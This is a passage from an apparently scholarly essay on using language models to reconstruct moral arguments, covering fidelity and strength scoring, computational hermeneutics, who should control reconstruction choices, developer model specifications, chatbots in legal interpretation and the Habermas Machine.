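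Rival schools within a tradition need separate reconstructions. Xunzi, a later Confucian, argued that human nature is bad and that people become good through deliberate effort, so a single list of "Confucian premises" about human nature would contradict itself or leave him out. Metz's table of six principles is a good model because it separates views that a summary of ubuntu would merge. The reconstructor should also include each school's objections to the others. Critics within a tradition often have better objections than outsiders do, and quoting them shows readers that the tradition has arguments as well as doctrines.

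The reconstructor should also record any choice it made for its own purposes, as Metz did when he left out religion. One line is enough, such as "This version omits the ancestors, whom some communities mention as a reason for reconciliation."

### Asking adherents and specialists

None of this shows that the result is right, so people who know the tradition should check it. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a suitable test for political views. Someone writes a statement of a position she rejects, and people who hold that position try to tell it apart from statements by their own side. For a moral tradition, one could mix machine reconstructions of a passage with reconstructions by adherents, and ask other adherents which are which. The reconstructions should have the same format and about the same length, or the adherents will judge by style. If they can pick out the machine's versions,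 their reasons for choosing them are likely to be the most useful result.

A reconstruction can pass the test by sounding right to people who know the subject well and still be something the author never said. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett and asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. Experts on his work then saw each of his answers beside four by the model. They picked Dennett's about 51% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing, but they mistook the model's words for his the rest of the time, and the model was primitive by present standards.

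For that reason, the judges should do more than guess. They can mark any line they would refuse to assert, say what is missing, and explain how they would answer the most obvious objection. Suppose the objection is that a cruel brother feels nothing for the child at the well. If a Confucian judge replies with a claim that isn't on the list of premises, such as that a heart can wither through neglect, the list is probably missing a premise.

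Adherents and specialists can judge different things. A specialist in classical Chinese, Confucian or not, can say whether *duan* could mean the end of a thread in the fourth century BC. An adherent can say whether she recognises the reasoning as hers. Her answer is good evidence of how people use Mencius's ideas now, but poor evidence of what he meant. When the specialist and the adherent disagree, the reconstruction should make clear whose argument it is.

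### When insiders disagree

Adherents also disagree with one another, sometimes about whether the tradition is still viable, so a panel representing all their views would not approve any single list. In *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu*, Matolino (2015) defends the view that ubuntu no longer suits modern conditions and that people should give it up, both as an ethical theory and as a way of life. Cees Maris, in *Philosophical racism and ubuntu*, calls ubuntu an essentially contested concept and finds that philosophers have developed it into African nationalism (Ramose), a humanist communitarianism (Metz) and liberalism (Mboti).

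Where people come from doesn't determine whether they are insiders. Etieyibo distinguishes between coming from a place and sharing an outlook, noting that someone from Nigeria can judge everything by Western standards. That seems correct, but it also lets anyone dismiss a critic from their own community by saying that she only looks like an insider. If the reconstructor accepts such dismissals, the panel will contain only people who agree. Matolino belongs on a panel about ubuntu for the same reason that a lapsed Catholic can usefully judge an account of Catholic teaching.

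A better approach is to choose judges according to the claim. If the reconstruction says that Tutu treated harmony as the greatest good, the judges should be people who know Tutu's writings. If it says how Akan speakers use a proverb, they should be Akan speakers, including some who dislike the proverb. A claim about a duty to marry and have children needs judges who are childless or unmarried, because they know what the duty costs and how people enforce it. And if the claim is about what "ubuntu" requires, without further detail, the disagreement among judges is a sign that the claim is too broad. The reconstruction should then report the split and who was on each side, since an average of Ramose and Mboti would be a view that neither of them holds. (Whether a community can forbid a reconstruction is a separate question from whether the reconstruction is accurate.)

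Metz has become relaxed about rival methods. In *Cross-cultural and applied ethics in the light of a relational moral theory*, a reply to critics of his later book on the subject, Metz (2025) suggests that two of them pursue their project while he pursues his. Years earlier, when people said "that's not ubuntu", he asked whether he was really supposed to call the theory "Metz's view". A reconstructor could describe the theory as Metz's principle, built from moral judgements that he finds more common in sub-Saharan Africa than in the West. Ramose could accept that description and still think the project is a mistake.

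## Comparing and reporting several reconstructions

When scholars disagree about ubuntu, a reconstructor can name who holds which reading. But scholars haven't interpreted most texts, so a reader who pastes in a short letter from a magazine can get only machine drafts. There may be many of these, and somebody has to decide which are worth showing her.

Suppose the letter reads: "Parents shouldn't read their teenagers' messages. It's a betrayal of trust." (This is a constructed example. The letter, its reconstructions and their scores are all fictional.) A reconstructor can handle the drafts in five steps:

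1. Sample many reconstructions.
2. Merge those that differ only in wording.
3. Reject those below a minimum fidelity, called the floor.
4. Compare the rest for fidelity and strength.
5. Report what depends on the choice between them.

Sampling should involve different prompts as well as repeated runs. Alternative reconstructions come from ambiguous words, missing premises and undetermined logical form, and a model may never vary how it handles one of these unless prompted to. Finding rare reconstructions also takes many runs. If a model produces a reconstruction in 2% of runs, 50 runs will miss it about 36% of the time, and 200 runs less than 2% of the time.

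A reconstructor can merge two drafts if no objection could defeat one without defeating the other. Any objection that defeats "one ought never to betray somebody's trust" also defeats "betraying somebody's trust is always wrong", and vice versa, so the reconstructor can drop one. "Always wrong" and "usually wrong" have to stay separate, because a single exception refutes only the first. A program that merges drafts by how similar they look could easily get this wrong.

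### Fidelity, strength and dominance

Give each remaining version X a fidelity score f(X) and a strength score s(X), both between 0 and 1. Strength here means how well the argument stands up to objections. Version X dominates version Y if

f(X) ≥ f(Y) and s(X) ≥ s(Y),

and X is strictly better on at least one of the two. An objection is robust if it succeeds against every undominated version that meets the floor.

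Here are five versions of the letter's argument, with a floor of 0.5:

| Version | Moral premise | f | s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One ought never to betray somebody's trust. | 0.9 | 0.3 | Stays |
| B | One ought not to betray somebody's trust, except to prevent serious harm. | 0.8 | 0.6 | Stays |
| C | One ought not to betray somebody's trust when there is an honest way to find out the same thing. | 0.6 | 0.85 | Stays |
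| D | One ought not to violate somebody's privacy, except to prevent serious harm. | 0.55 | 0.6 | Dominated by B |
| E | One ought not to upset one's child when it achieves nothing. | 0.3 | 0.95 | Below the floor |

Reconstructions A, B and C share the premise that reading a teenager's messages betrays their trust. D instead has a premise about privacy, and E has one about upsetting the child. In each reconstruction, the conclusion has the same exceptions as the moral premise.

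E is almost impossible to refute, since hardly anybody favours upsetting children needlessly, but it is a poor account of a letter about betrayal. D is as strong as B but less faithful, so B dominates it, and so does C. None of A, B and C dominates another, because the stronger versions are less faithful. The reconstructor can apply the fidelity floor before or after looking for dominated versions and get the same result. A version that dominates another is at least as faithful, so nothing below the floor can dominate something above it.

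One objection concerns a father who reads his fourteen-year-old daughter's messages to find out where she went when she hasn't come home. Few people would blame him, so his case defeats A, which has no exceptions. It doesn't defeat B, because he is trying to prevent serious harm, or C, because he can't ask her.

Another parent gave her son a phone on the understanding that she would read his messages now and then. She betrays nobody when she reads them. This is a counterexample to the premise that A, B and C share, so it defeats all three, and a reader can use it without knowing which version the writer had in mind.

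Raising the floor to 0.7 removes C, so an objection has to defeat only A and B to be robust. Suppose a boy has been taking small sums from his sister's purse, and his mother reads his messages after he lies to her about it. Many parents would think she was right to read them. If they are correct, the case defeats B, because petty theft isn't serious harm. It doesn't defeat C, because she had already tried the honest way by asking him. This objection is robust with a floor of 0.7 but not with a floor of 0.5.

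Raising the floor can add robust objections but never remove them, because each objection then has fewer versions to defeat. Hostile critics will therefore prefer a higher floor than friendly ones. A reconstructor can avoid this dispute by reporting a threshold for each objection, which is the fidelity of the most faithful undominated version that survives it. The objection is robust at any floor above its threshold. The thresholds are 0.3 for the agreed phone (which version E survives), 0.6 for the stolen money and 0.8 for the missing daughter.

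If the two scores were combined into a weighted total, the winner would depend on how much weight fidelity gets. Among the three remaining versions, C has the highest total if fidelity gets less than about 56% of the weight, B if it gets between that and 75%, and A if it gets more than 75%. A weighted total also assumes that the size of the gap between two scores, such as 0.3 and 0.6, is meaningful. Dominance uses only the order of the scores, which is about as much as a judge can reliably provide.

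### Testing the comparison

The strength score depends on the moral opinions of the judge who assigns it. Someone who thinks parents may do whatever keeps a child safe will find C too strict. If he rates its strength at 0.6 or lower, B dominates it, and C drops out of the report without the reader learning it existed. D is less likely to be dropped by mistake, because with its fidelity unchanged, its strength would have to exceed 0.85 for it to stay. One remedy is to have several judges with different moral views, either people or differently instructed models, do the scoring, and to keep any version that is undominated on at least one judge's scores. The same judges should decide whether each objection succeeds, because the verdict on the mother and the stolen money is also a moral opinion.

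Automatic scores avoid this problem only by measuring less. Betz and Richardson score their two requirements for a reconstruction separately, which is a precedent for keeping s and f apart. Their program computes all six scores for systematic correctness, which include checks for validity, circularity, repeated statements, and steps that don't fit the inference pattern they name. Version A could get full marks on all six, but none of them measures whether it is plausible that one ought never to betray somebody's trust.

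A more serious problem is that drafts from one model may all leave out the same thing. None of the five versions contains the words "in secret", yet "betrayal" suggests them. If the shared premise says that reading a teenager's messages *in secret* betrays their trust, A, B and C become stronger and arguably no less faithful, so the new versions dominate the old ones. The objection about the agreed phone now fails against all three, because the boy knows that his mother reads his messages. Its threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.9, so it had seemed robust only because every draft made the same omission.

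More runs won't fix an omission that the model always makes. A second model may help, though it could have learned from much the same text. It is probably more effective to ask a person or a model, for each objection that looks robust, to write the most faithful reconstruction that avoids it. The judge can then score that version like any other. This could lead to endless repairs, so the judge has to score fidelity strictly. The report should also mention any objection that applies to the author's wording but not to the repaired argument, so that the person who raised it doesn't seem to have misunderstood the argument.

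If 70 out of 100 drafts are version A, that count reflects at most how people commonly use such words, and a judge should already have considered that when scoring fidelity. Suppose two people write exactly the same letter, one meaning A and the other B. A model given only the letter will produce the same mixture of drafts for both, so the count can't show which of them meant A.

Large samples also let more misreadings through. DeepA2's pooled drafts showed that finding a valid argument is easy. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of misreadings, about ten in a thousand will score above the floor. The strongest of them may then dominate more faithful versions whose scores are correct, or at least stay on the list. Someone should reread the strongest surviving reconstruction against the text before anybody relies on it.

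Discarding dominated reconstructions can also lose something useful. Suppose a girl takes it for granted that her parents look at her phone, although nobody has ever discussed it. They can't betray her trust by looking, even in secret, because she never trusted them not to. This case defeats A, B and C but not D, since her parents may still be violating her privacy. D is dominated because it is no stronger than B overall, but it has different weaknesses. A reconstructor should therefore test the robust objections against the dominated versions too, and mention any version they don't defeat.

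Finally, readers can use only a few versions, probably about three at most for a text of two sentences. If more remain, the reconstructor should keep those that are open to different objections, because a reader gains little from a fourth version that fails whenever the third does.

### Computational hermeneutics

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, describe a method in which a person repeatedly revises one reconstruction until its parts fit together, rather than collecting and comparing rivals. They call this computational hermeneutics, after the theory of interpretation.

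The person first decides which sentences should be true and which should follow from which, then chooses a logic and translates the argument into it. A theorem prover searches for a proof of the conclusion, while a model finder searches for a countermodel, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Depending on the result, she changes the translation, redefines a term, adds a premise or switches to another logic, and tests again. A test often takes a few seconds, so she can try hundreds of variants that would take weeks on paper. She stops when further changes bring no real improvement.

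The method is deliberately circular, because how to translate a sentence depends on whether the whole argument works, which in turn depends on how each sentence is translated. To judge a translation, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller borrow two criteria from Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. A translation shouldn't make intuitively bad arguments valid, and the more intuitively good arguments it makes valid, the better. Both criteria require looking at other arguments that contain the same sentence, which gives some protection against a translation invented to rescue a single conclusion.

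The most detailed case is in Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018). *A Case Study on Computational Hermeneutics* takes an argument for the existence of God by the philosopher E. J. Lowe through seven series of revisions. Lowe argues from eight premises. Roughly, he claims that some abstract things, such as numbers, exist necessarily, meaning in every possible world (every complete way things could have been). He also claims that abstract things depend for their existence on something that doesn't depend on anything else, and that nothing that merely happens to exist can explain the existence of something necessary. He concludes that there is a necessary concrete being, which is how he defines God.

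The first translation failed because the model finder produced a countermodel in which something was abstract in one world and concrete in another. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a premise that abstract things are abstract in every relevant world. A countermodel remained, even when they strengthened the logic. It contained concrete things that didn't exist, so they added a premise that whatever is concrete exists. The prover then found a proof, which needed three premises that Lowe hadn't stated: the two above and the modal principle that whatever is the case is necessarily possible. The proof didn't use any of his premises about explanation.

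In the third series they tried another repair, treating explanation as the reverse of dependence, so that y explains x exactly when x depends on y. This also gave a valid argument once they added a different modal principle. But Lowe had explicitly denied that the two are related this way. A dent can't exist without a surface, for example, but the surface isn't the reason there is a dent. The fourth series relied on a definition of dependence that Lowe had offered only as an illustration, and he had noted that his argument didn't formally use it. That version proves the conclusion without mentioning explanation.

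Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say such work made them ask how far they had departed from the original argument and whether they were still doing justice to its author. Yet the version they settled on after the seventh series again makes explanation the reverse of dependence, a claim that Lowe rejected in writing. That version may well be the neatest of the seven, but including this claim should count against its fidelity, and the version from the second series should be reported alongside it.

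As a matter of charity, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller assume "from the outset" that an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, and they disregard translations on which it doesn't. They also assume that the author accepts roughly the same logical rules as the interpreter. They therefore always treat a countermodel as evidence against the translation rather than against Lowe's reasoning. Since the method can't show that Lowe reasoned badly, the validity of the final version is no evidence that he reasoned well. The final version does show what one has to accept to make the argument valid, so a critic who rejects the modal principle knows exactly what to attack.

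The same assumption matters more in a moral argument. In *Reason and Morality*, Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all agents have a right to freedom and well-being. The agent reasons as follows: I regard my purposes as good; I need freedom and well-being for any purpose; so they are necessary goods for me; so I have a right to them; and the same goes for every other agent. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, made this argument valid with several changes. They defined what it is to interfere with something. They replaced the principle that "ought" implies "can" with the principle that if something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible, which they consider closer to Gewirth's wording. They also added the premise that if something is necessarily good from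 an agent's perspective, it ought to be realised where possible.

That last addition is a moral bridging premise that takes the argument from what an agent values to what ought to happen. A sceptic about Gewirth's argument would probably dispute it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller classify it as a meaning postulate, an axiom about how a term is used. They are open about having added it, but the classification makes a substantial moral claim look like part of the definition of "good". The model finder confirmed that all the axioms are consistent, but a consistent set of axioms can still include a false moral claim.

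Choosing the logic can also settle a moral question. Only some logics of obligation allow a person to have conflicting duties. Suppose someone argues: "You say you ought to be at the wedding and you ought to be at the funeral. They are at the same time, so you are wrong about one of them." The argument is valid only in a logic that rules out conflicting duties. The 2019 framework paper *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* treats the search for the most suitable logic of obligation as unfinished and leaves the choice to the user. A reconstructor should therefore report the logic along with the premises whenever a different logic would change the result.

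An author's opponents can provide further evidence. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020), in *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca*, apply the approach to part of a debate about climate engineering, and represent which arguments attack or support which others. The interpreter looks for translations on which each argument attacks or supports the arguments it was meant to. If everyone in a debate took a remark as an objection to some proposal, a reading on which it is not an objection is probably wrong. This is charitable to the whole debate, so it has the same limitation as before. Sometimes an objection doesn't actually count against the proposal, and the interpreter shouldn't repair it.

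Computational hermeneutics works well with comparing versions. Countermodels are a good source of new versions, as when the agreed phone led to "in secret", and each series of revisions produces a candidate to score. It is important to keep the candidates that the next revision replaces.

### A model report

The reader's report on the letter about teenagers' messages could look like this. It omits the scores because a figure such as 0.6 would seem more precise than it is, but the reconstructor should keep them for anyone who asks.

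A letter says, "Parents shouldn't read their teenagers' messages. It's a betrayal of trust." We paraphrase its premise as "Reading a teenager's messages in secret betrays their trust", inferring "in secret" from "betrayal". To conclude that parents shouldn't read their teenagers' messages in secret, we have to supply one of three moral premises: (a) one ought never to betray somebody's trust; (b) one ought not to betray it, except to prevent serious harm; or (c) one ought not to betray it when there is an honest way to find out the same thing. Any exceptions in the premise carry over to the conclusion. The choice depends on which exceptions the writer would allow. The letter mentions none, which favours (a), but people often state moral rules without their exceptions, and we found nothing else by the writer on the subject. Every version faces the objection that some teenagers take it for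 granted that their parents look, so reading their messages, even in secret, betrays no trust. An argument from privacy might escape this objection, but the letter doesn't mention privacy. An objection to (a) and (b) only is that a mother may read her son's messages to find out about petty theft after he has lied to her, though some readers will disagree. An objection to (a) only is that a father may read his daughter's messages when she is missing. The letter's original wording, but not our reconstruction, is also open to the objection that some parents read messages by agreement, which betrays nobody.

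## Deciding who controls the choices

The model report on the letter about teenagers' messages listed three moral premises in a particular order, all above a minimum level of fidelity. Someone chose the order and the minimum, and another person could have chosen differently without misreading the letter.

Such choices matter most when people act on the result. Suppose a town council wants to sell its allotments, the small plots that it rents to residents for growing vegetables, and offers the tenants a new site across town. (This case is constructed too.) A retired bus driver writes to the council: "You mustn't sell the allotments. Families have worked that soil for eighty years." The council uses a language model to reconstruct the letters it receives, and at least three moral premises would complete hers:

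- Claim: people whose families have worked land for generations have a claim to go on using it.
- Heritage: a town ought not to destroy what generations of its people have built up.
- Welfare: a town ought not to take away something that does its residents a lot of good.

The new site is a fairly good answer to the welfare version, since people can garden there too, but a poor answer to the heritage version, as it lacks the old site's eighty years of cultivation. The claim version has a different weakness, because most of the present tenants might be newcomers. Whoever picks the version therefore largely decides whether the council has answered her.

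### Five choices and five possible owners

Somebody has to decide the purpose of the reconstruction, because it determines how far the program may improve on the letter. Somebody also has to choose the kind and degree of charity, set the fidelity floor, and decide which premises the program may add, such as whether it may add that gardening is good for people when the letter never mentions it. The remaining choice is which version readers see first, which matters because a councillor with two hundred letters to read will probably read only one version of each.

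These choices could fall to the author, the user who asks for the reconstruction, the community that holds the view, the model's developer, or the institution that deploys the model.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Stake | Incentive to distort | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Knows best what she meant, if she had decided | High, since the argument carries her name | To improve the argument after hearing objections | Answers for her letter, less clearly for a program's version |
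| User | Knows what he needs the argument for | Depends on what he does with it | To get a version that suits his side | Little, unless he publishes |
| Community | Knows the shared terms and background | High, if others will judge it by the result | To hide dissent or embarrassing views | Unclear, unless members choose who speaks |
| Developer | Knows the system but not the letter | Low in any single case | To avoid offence and keep customers | To customers and regulators, hardly at all to authors |
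| Institution | Knows the decision and the procedure | High, since it has to decide | To get arguments it can answer | To voters, courts or members |

The author has the best claim to say what she meant, but she can also improve her argument afterwards. If a councillor points out how recent most of the tenancies are, the author may reply that she was talking about heritage all along. Perhaps she was, but she would have the same motive to say so if she wasn't. Knowing what she meant also doesn't make her the judge of how well she argued or of what her words conveyed to other people.

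The best argument for letting users decide how charitably a program reconstructs an argument is that the reconstruction serves their purposes. A student who wants the strongest version of a bus driver's argument for keeping allotments is free to look for it, whatever the driver had in mind. But another user may want an easy target, and a low-charity setting would give him a weak version that looks like the program's neutral output.

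The community has a claim to control the choices when the letter will represent more people than its author. If the council files it under "the tenants' view", the other tenants have to live with the result, and they may know things that she took for granted. Adherents of a view can, however, judge whether a reconstruction is accurate without having a right to decide what it contains. The main objection is that somebody has to speak for the community, and might leave some members out, as the committee of an allotment society might leave out the tenants who would rather have the new site.

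A developer can test a model's default way of reconstructing arguments on thousands of texts, notice that it turns everything into an argument about welfare, and correct the habit. Individual authors and users can't do this. But because the default applies so widely, the developer's own biases are harder to escape, and the people affected can't vote to replace the developer.

The best argument for letting the institution decide is that she can vote out the council. The council also has to defend its procedure in public and often in court. But it has the most to gain from the welfare version.

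None of the five does well in every column, so it seems better to divide the choices than to give them all to one party. The person who will use the reconstruction can reasonably set its purpose, which mostly determines the kind of charity. The author should have the strongest say about which supplied premises she holds. Nobody who wants a particular outcome should set the floor or the order after seeing the drafts, because raising the floor can make an objection robust when it wasn't before.

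### Settling the reading with the author

The obvious way to find out what the bus driver meant is to ask her. Jakub Pruś and Piotr Sikora make this part of the principle of charity in *The Dialectical Principle of Charity* (2023). As Stevens describes their account, the interpreter reaches the charitable reading by discussing with the arguer what she may have meant. The council would ask the bus driver about its doubt, revise its reading in light of her answer, and only then reply to her argument. This has a clear advantage over interpreting the letter without her, since her answer provides evidence that the letter doesn't contain. She would also find it harder to complain later that the council attacked something she never said.

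Stevens accepts that asking the arguer what she meant sometimes works, but doubts that it can replace charity. An arguer may be unable to put her argument better without the interpreter's help. Asking also requires the interpreter to notice that another reading is possible, and Stevens suspects that uncharitable interpreters mostly don't. Nobody can check their understanding after every argument, so the interpreter has to stay alert for the right occasions to ask and spend time on them.

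A program reduces some of these difficulties. It can list several readings before anyone asks a question, which helps people notice them, provided the right reading is on the list. The need for help is harder to address, because help can easily become suggestion. For example, somebody who has never thought about the issue may say yes when asked, "Do you mean that the tenants have a claim to the land?"

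Questions about cases are probably safer than questions about premises. The council could ask her whether selling would still be wrong if all the present tenants had arrived last year, on plots that other people had dug for eighty years. A yes counts against the claim version. It could then ask whether selling would still be wrong if the new site were just as good for gardening, and a yes to that counts against the welfare version. She can answer both questions without writing a premise, and if she says yes to both, only the heritage version of the three remains.

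A reviewer suggested another method to Stevens, in which the interpreter starts with a reading that makes sense to him, offers it to the arguer, and corrects it using her response. Stevens thinks this could work. A machine adds the risk that the arguer will accept a polished paragraph because it is better than what she wrote. The program should therefore offer at least two versions, let her reject them all, and ask "Is this what you were saying?" rather than "Are you happy with this?" People can recognise an argument without liking it, and Stevens's own test for excessive distortion is whether the arguer would still recognise the argument as hers.

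Often the author can't be consulted. If she is dead, her other writings are the best substitute. Her children or literary executors may have useful evidence, such as letters, but they have no special authority to say what she meant, and they may want her to look good. If she is alive and doesn't reply, the reconstructor should say so and give the date of the request. Her silence doesn't show consent, because she may never have read the request.

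Evasive authors need different treatment. A candidate for mayor who says "families come first on the allotments" may want the tenants to hear a promise and the house-builders to hear something vaguer. When asked which she means, she repeats the sentence. A reconstructor that picked the stronger reading would favour her over the voters. It would do better to print both readings with the question she declined to answer, and she would have little ground for complaint if critics responded to either. But an author who hasn't made up her mind may sound much the same, so the report should record what the author said without guessing at a motive.

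If she answers with something new, the reconstructor should record its date and keep the old version. The council should respond to her improved argument because it wants to make a good decision. A newspaper that criticised her first letter need not treat the improvement as part of that letter.

### What developers already decide

Most people who paste a letter into a chatbot don't specify any of the five choices, so the developer's defaults apply. Some of these defaults are lines in a prompt, like the charity rules in AAR and GAAR. The large companies also publish general documents on how their models should behave, and these cover contested moral views.

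In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its assistant to answer questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal by giving relevant context, including laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance. Fundamental human rights violations such as slavery and genocide are an exception, and the assistant should clearly state that they are wrong. When a topic has several perspectives, the assistant should present the strongest arguments for each and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. It should describe less mainstream traditions respectfully and in their cultural context. In one example, a user asks about the *jirga*, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. In the good answer, the assistant explains why communities value the council and mentions criticism of some of its rulings, while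 in the bad one it says that modern courts should replace it.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither summary mentions a change to these rules. The August update clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That guidance is sensible when a user's question rests on a mistake, but a reconstruction has to keep an author's false premise in the list so that readers can see it is hers and reject it.

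Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company published in January and uses in training. Anthropic wants its model Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints if asked, represent multiple perspectives where there is no moral or empirical consensus, and prefer neutral words to loaded ones. By default, Claude should keep its opinions on issues such as abortion to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do.

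Both companies thus favour strong arguments for positions, which may differ from the arguments a particular person made. The strongest argument for keeping allotments may have nothing to do with soil or families, so a model that presented the best case for the bus driver's view as her own argument would follow the instruction but misreport the letter. Anthropic, for other reasons, distinguishes sincere assertions, which have to be true, from performative ones. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, Claude isn't lying when it writes things it doesn't hold, because both sides know that the essay is a performance. "The bus driver argues that gardening is good for people" is a sincere assertion about the bus driver, so it has to match what she argued even if the user asked for the strongest version.

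Businesses that build products on these models can change the defaults. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it says no and argues against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It generally allows developers broad latitude, though some intentional deception breaks its usage policies. It is stricter about ChatGPT, its own consumer product, where third-party customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Anthropic also lets businesses switch off balanced perspectives, for instance to provide one-sided material for debate practice.

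The instructions can be hard to discover. By default, OpenAI has the assistant keep the wording of a developer's instructions private, but the assistant mustn't quietly apply them in a way that would mislead the user, unless the developer has explicitly marked them as confidential. Anthropic requires Claude to admit, if someone asks, that confidential instructions exist. The bus driver could therefore learn that the council's system has hidden instructions, but the council would have to tell residents whether one of them is to prefer arguments about welfare.

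General rules also leave room for interpretation, so the model that applies a published rule has some control over the result. When OpenAI compared public views with the Model Spec, it had a reasoning model rank answers by how well they followed the document. OpenAI conceded that vague rules, such as the one that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, could be interpreted differently and lead to different rankings.

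OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for leaving so much to developers and users. If models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a fair point about obedience, but OpenAI still influences reconstructions, because when no one gives an instruction, the model still has to choose some premise to fill the gap.

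The legal scholar Yuval Shany raises a different objection in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. He argues that Anthropic addresses its constitution primarily to Claude and underplays its effects on individuals and humanity, whereas OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for human readers. The bus driver is even less a part of the conversation than the readers he has in mind, since she is not the model, the business or the user.

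### Why judges shouldn't ask a chatbot what a law means

Courts have already had to consider how much authority a chatbot's reading deserves. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US appeals court judge, asked chatbots about two disputed phrases. The questions were whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy and whether a robber who points a gun at someone has "physically restrained" them. Judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan have also used chatbots to interpret the law.

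In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argue that judges should not ask a chatbot such questions directly. They reject four beliefs that make this seem reasonable: that training data reflects how people naturally use language, that companies optimise chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary language, that a chatbot can accurately summarise the patterns in its own training data, and that it is less biased than dictionaries and other traditional tools. In an experiment designed to provoke biased judgements, they found that extremely subtle changes to a judge's prompt, which a judge might make unintentionally, could produce opposite answers. They call this "prejudiced prompting", and it undermines the hope that chatbots would stop judges from picking whichever dictionary suits them.

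Most of this applies to reconstruction. If a councillor asks what people usually mean by having "worked" some soil, the chatbot writes a plausible sentence without counting actual uses of the word. The point about prompts applies in full, because an official who dislikes the heritage version can reword the request until that version disappears, and the final printout won't show the earlier attempts.

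One difference makes the case against relying on a chatbot stronger here. American judges mostly ask what the words of a statute would convey to an ordinary reader, so accurate evidence of ordinary usage would at least answer their question. The council wants to know what one woman meant, and even a perfect survey of usage would leave that open. (It would be more relevant to a newspaper column, where readers may act on the ordinary sense whatever the columnist intended.)

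Two other differences weaken it. A judge's interpretation can make someone lose money or spend years in prison, whereas a student who gets a bad reconstruction of the letter can throw it away. Reconstruction also often needs several readings, while a court needs one. Waldon and colleagues themselves recommend using language models as "dialectical partners" that raise arguments about meaning a judge has overlooked, while the judge keeps control of the reasoning, and they demonstrate this with the phrase "physically restrained". Having a model produce rival readings for a person to check is the same kind of use.

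Their checklist for responsible use also applies well here: choosing open models and interfaces, recording the settings, trying several models and prompts, verifying specific claims independently, and bringing in experts. An official who had to publish every prompt would find it harder to keep trying prompts until one produced the reading they wanted.

### The Habermas Machine

A research group at Google DeepMind gave people more direct control over what a model wrote on their behalf. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that political decisions get their legitimacy from free discussion among equals. It worked in rounds:

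1. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted many statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose a few to show.
3. The members ranked those statements, and each wrote a criticism of the winner.
4. The model used the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members ranked again.

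The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The team replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people, selected to resemble the population of the United Kingdom.

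The 56% is a modest lead, and it doesn't show that the machine beats a professional, because the human mediators were other participants. But the system used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and a current model would presumably write better drafts. The developers acknowledged that the machine couldn't check facts or keep a discussion on topic. Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, also worried in the *Guardian* that a minority might be too small to influence the group's statement and still suffer most from the result, and that participants had no chance to explain their feelings to each other. The team did find that the successful statements incorporated dissenting views as well as the majority's.

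In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues consider whether such systems could ease the old conflict between including many people, letting them deliberate properly and treating them as equals. They see promise on all three counts but think much empirical and theoretical work remains.

The council could copy the criticism stage. A tenant who can write "you have left out the soil" has more power than one who can only choose between two drafts, because she can introduce something that no draft contained. The council should be more careful about copying the ranking. The participants ranked statements by how far they endorsed them, which is the right test for a joint statement that nobody had written before. But the bus driver has already written her letter, and she might well rank the welfare version first because it seems most likely to persuade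 the council. Her form should have separate questions about which version she meant and which one she now prefers.

Merging the letters would cause another problem, because a statement acceptable to all the tenants might be only that the allotments matter to the town. That would leave out the claim, the heritage and the soil. If the council wants to know what the tenants can agree on, it should ask for that in addition to the reconstructions of their separate arguments.

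### Defaults, settings, approval, correction and records

There are at least five practical ways to divide control. A developer or institution can set a default. Users can adjust settings themselves. Authors can approve a reconstruction before anyone publishes it, or have a standing right to correct it afterwards. Whoever produces the reconstruction can keep an open record of the choices. The value of each arrangement depends on what the reconstruction is used for.

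| Arrangement | Private study | Published attribution | Public decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | Good starting point | Should favour fidelity | Needed before the letters arrive |
| User settings | Most useful here | Acceptable if the publisher discloses them | Unsafe for officials with a side |
| Author approval | Unnecessary | Worth seeking, but not as a veto | Worth offering, too slow to require |
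| Right of correction | Little use, since the author never sees the result | Essential | Essential, before the vote |
| Open record | Brief notes are enough | Short version beside the text | Full version, with prompts and rejected readings |

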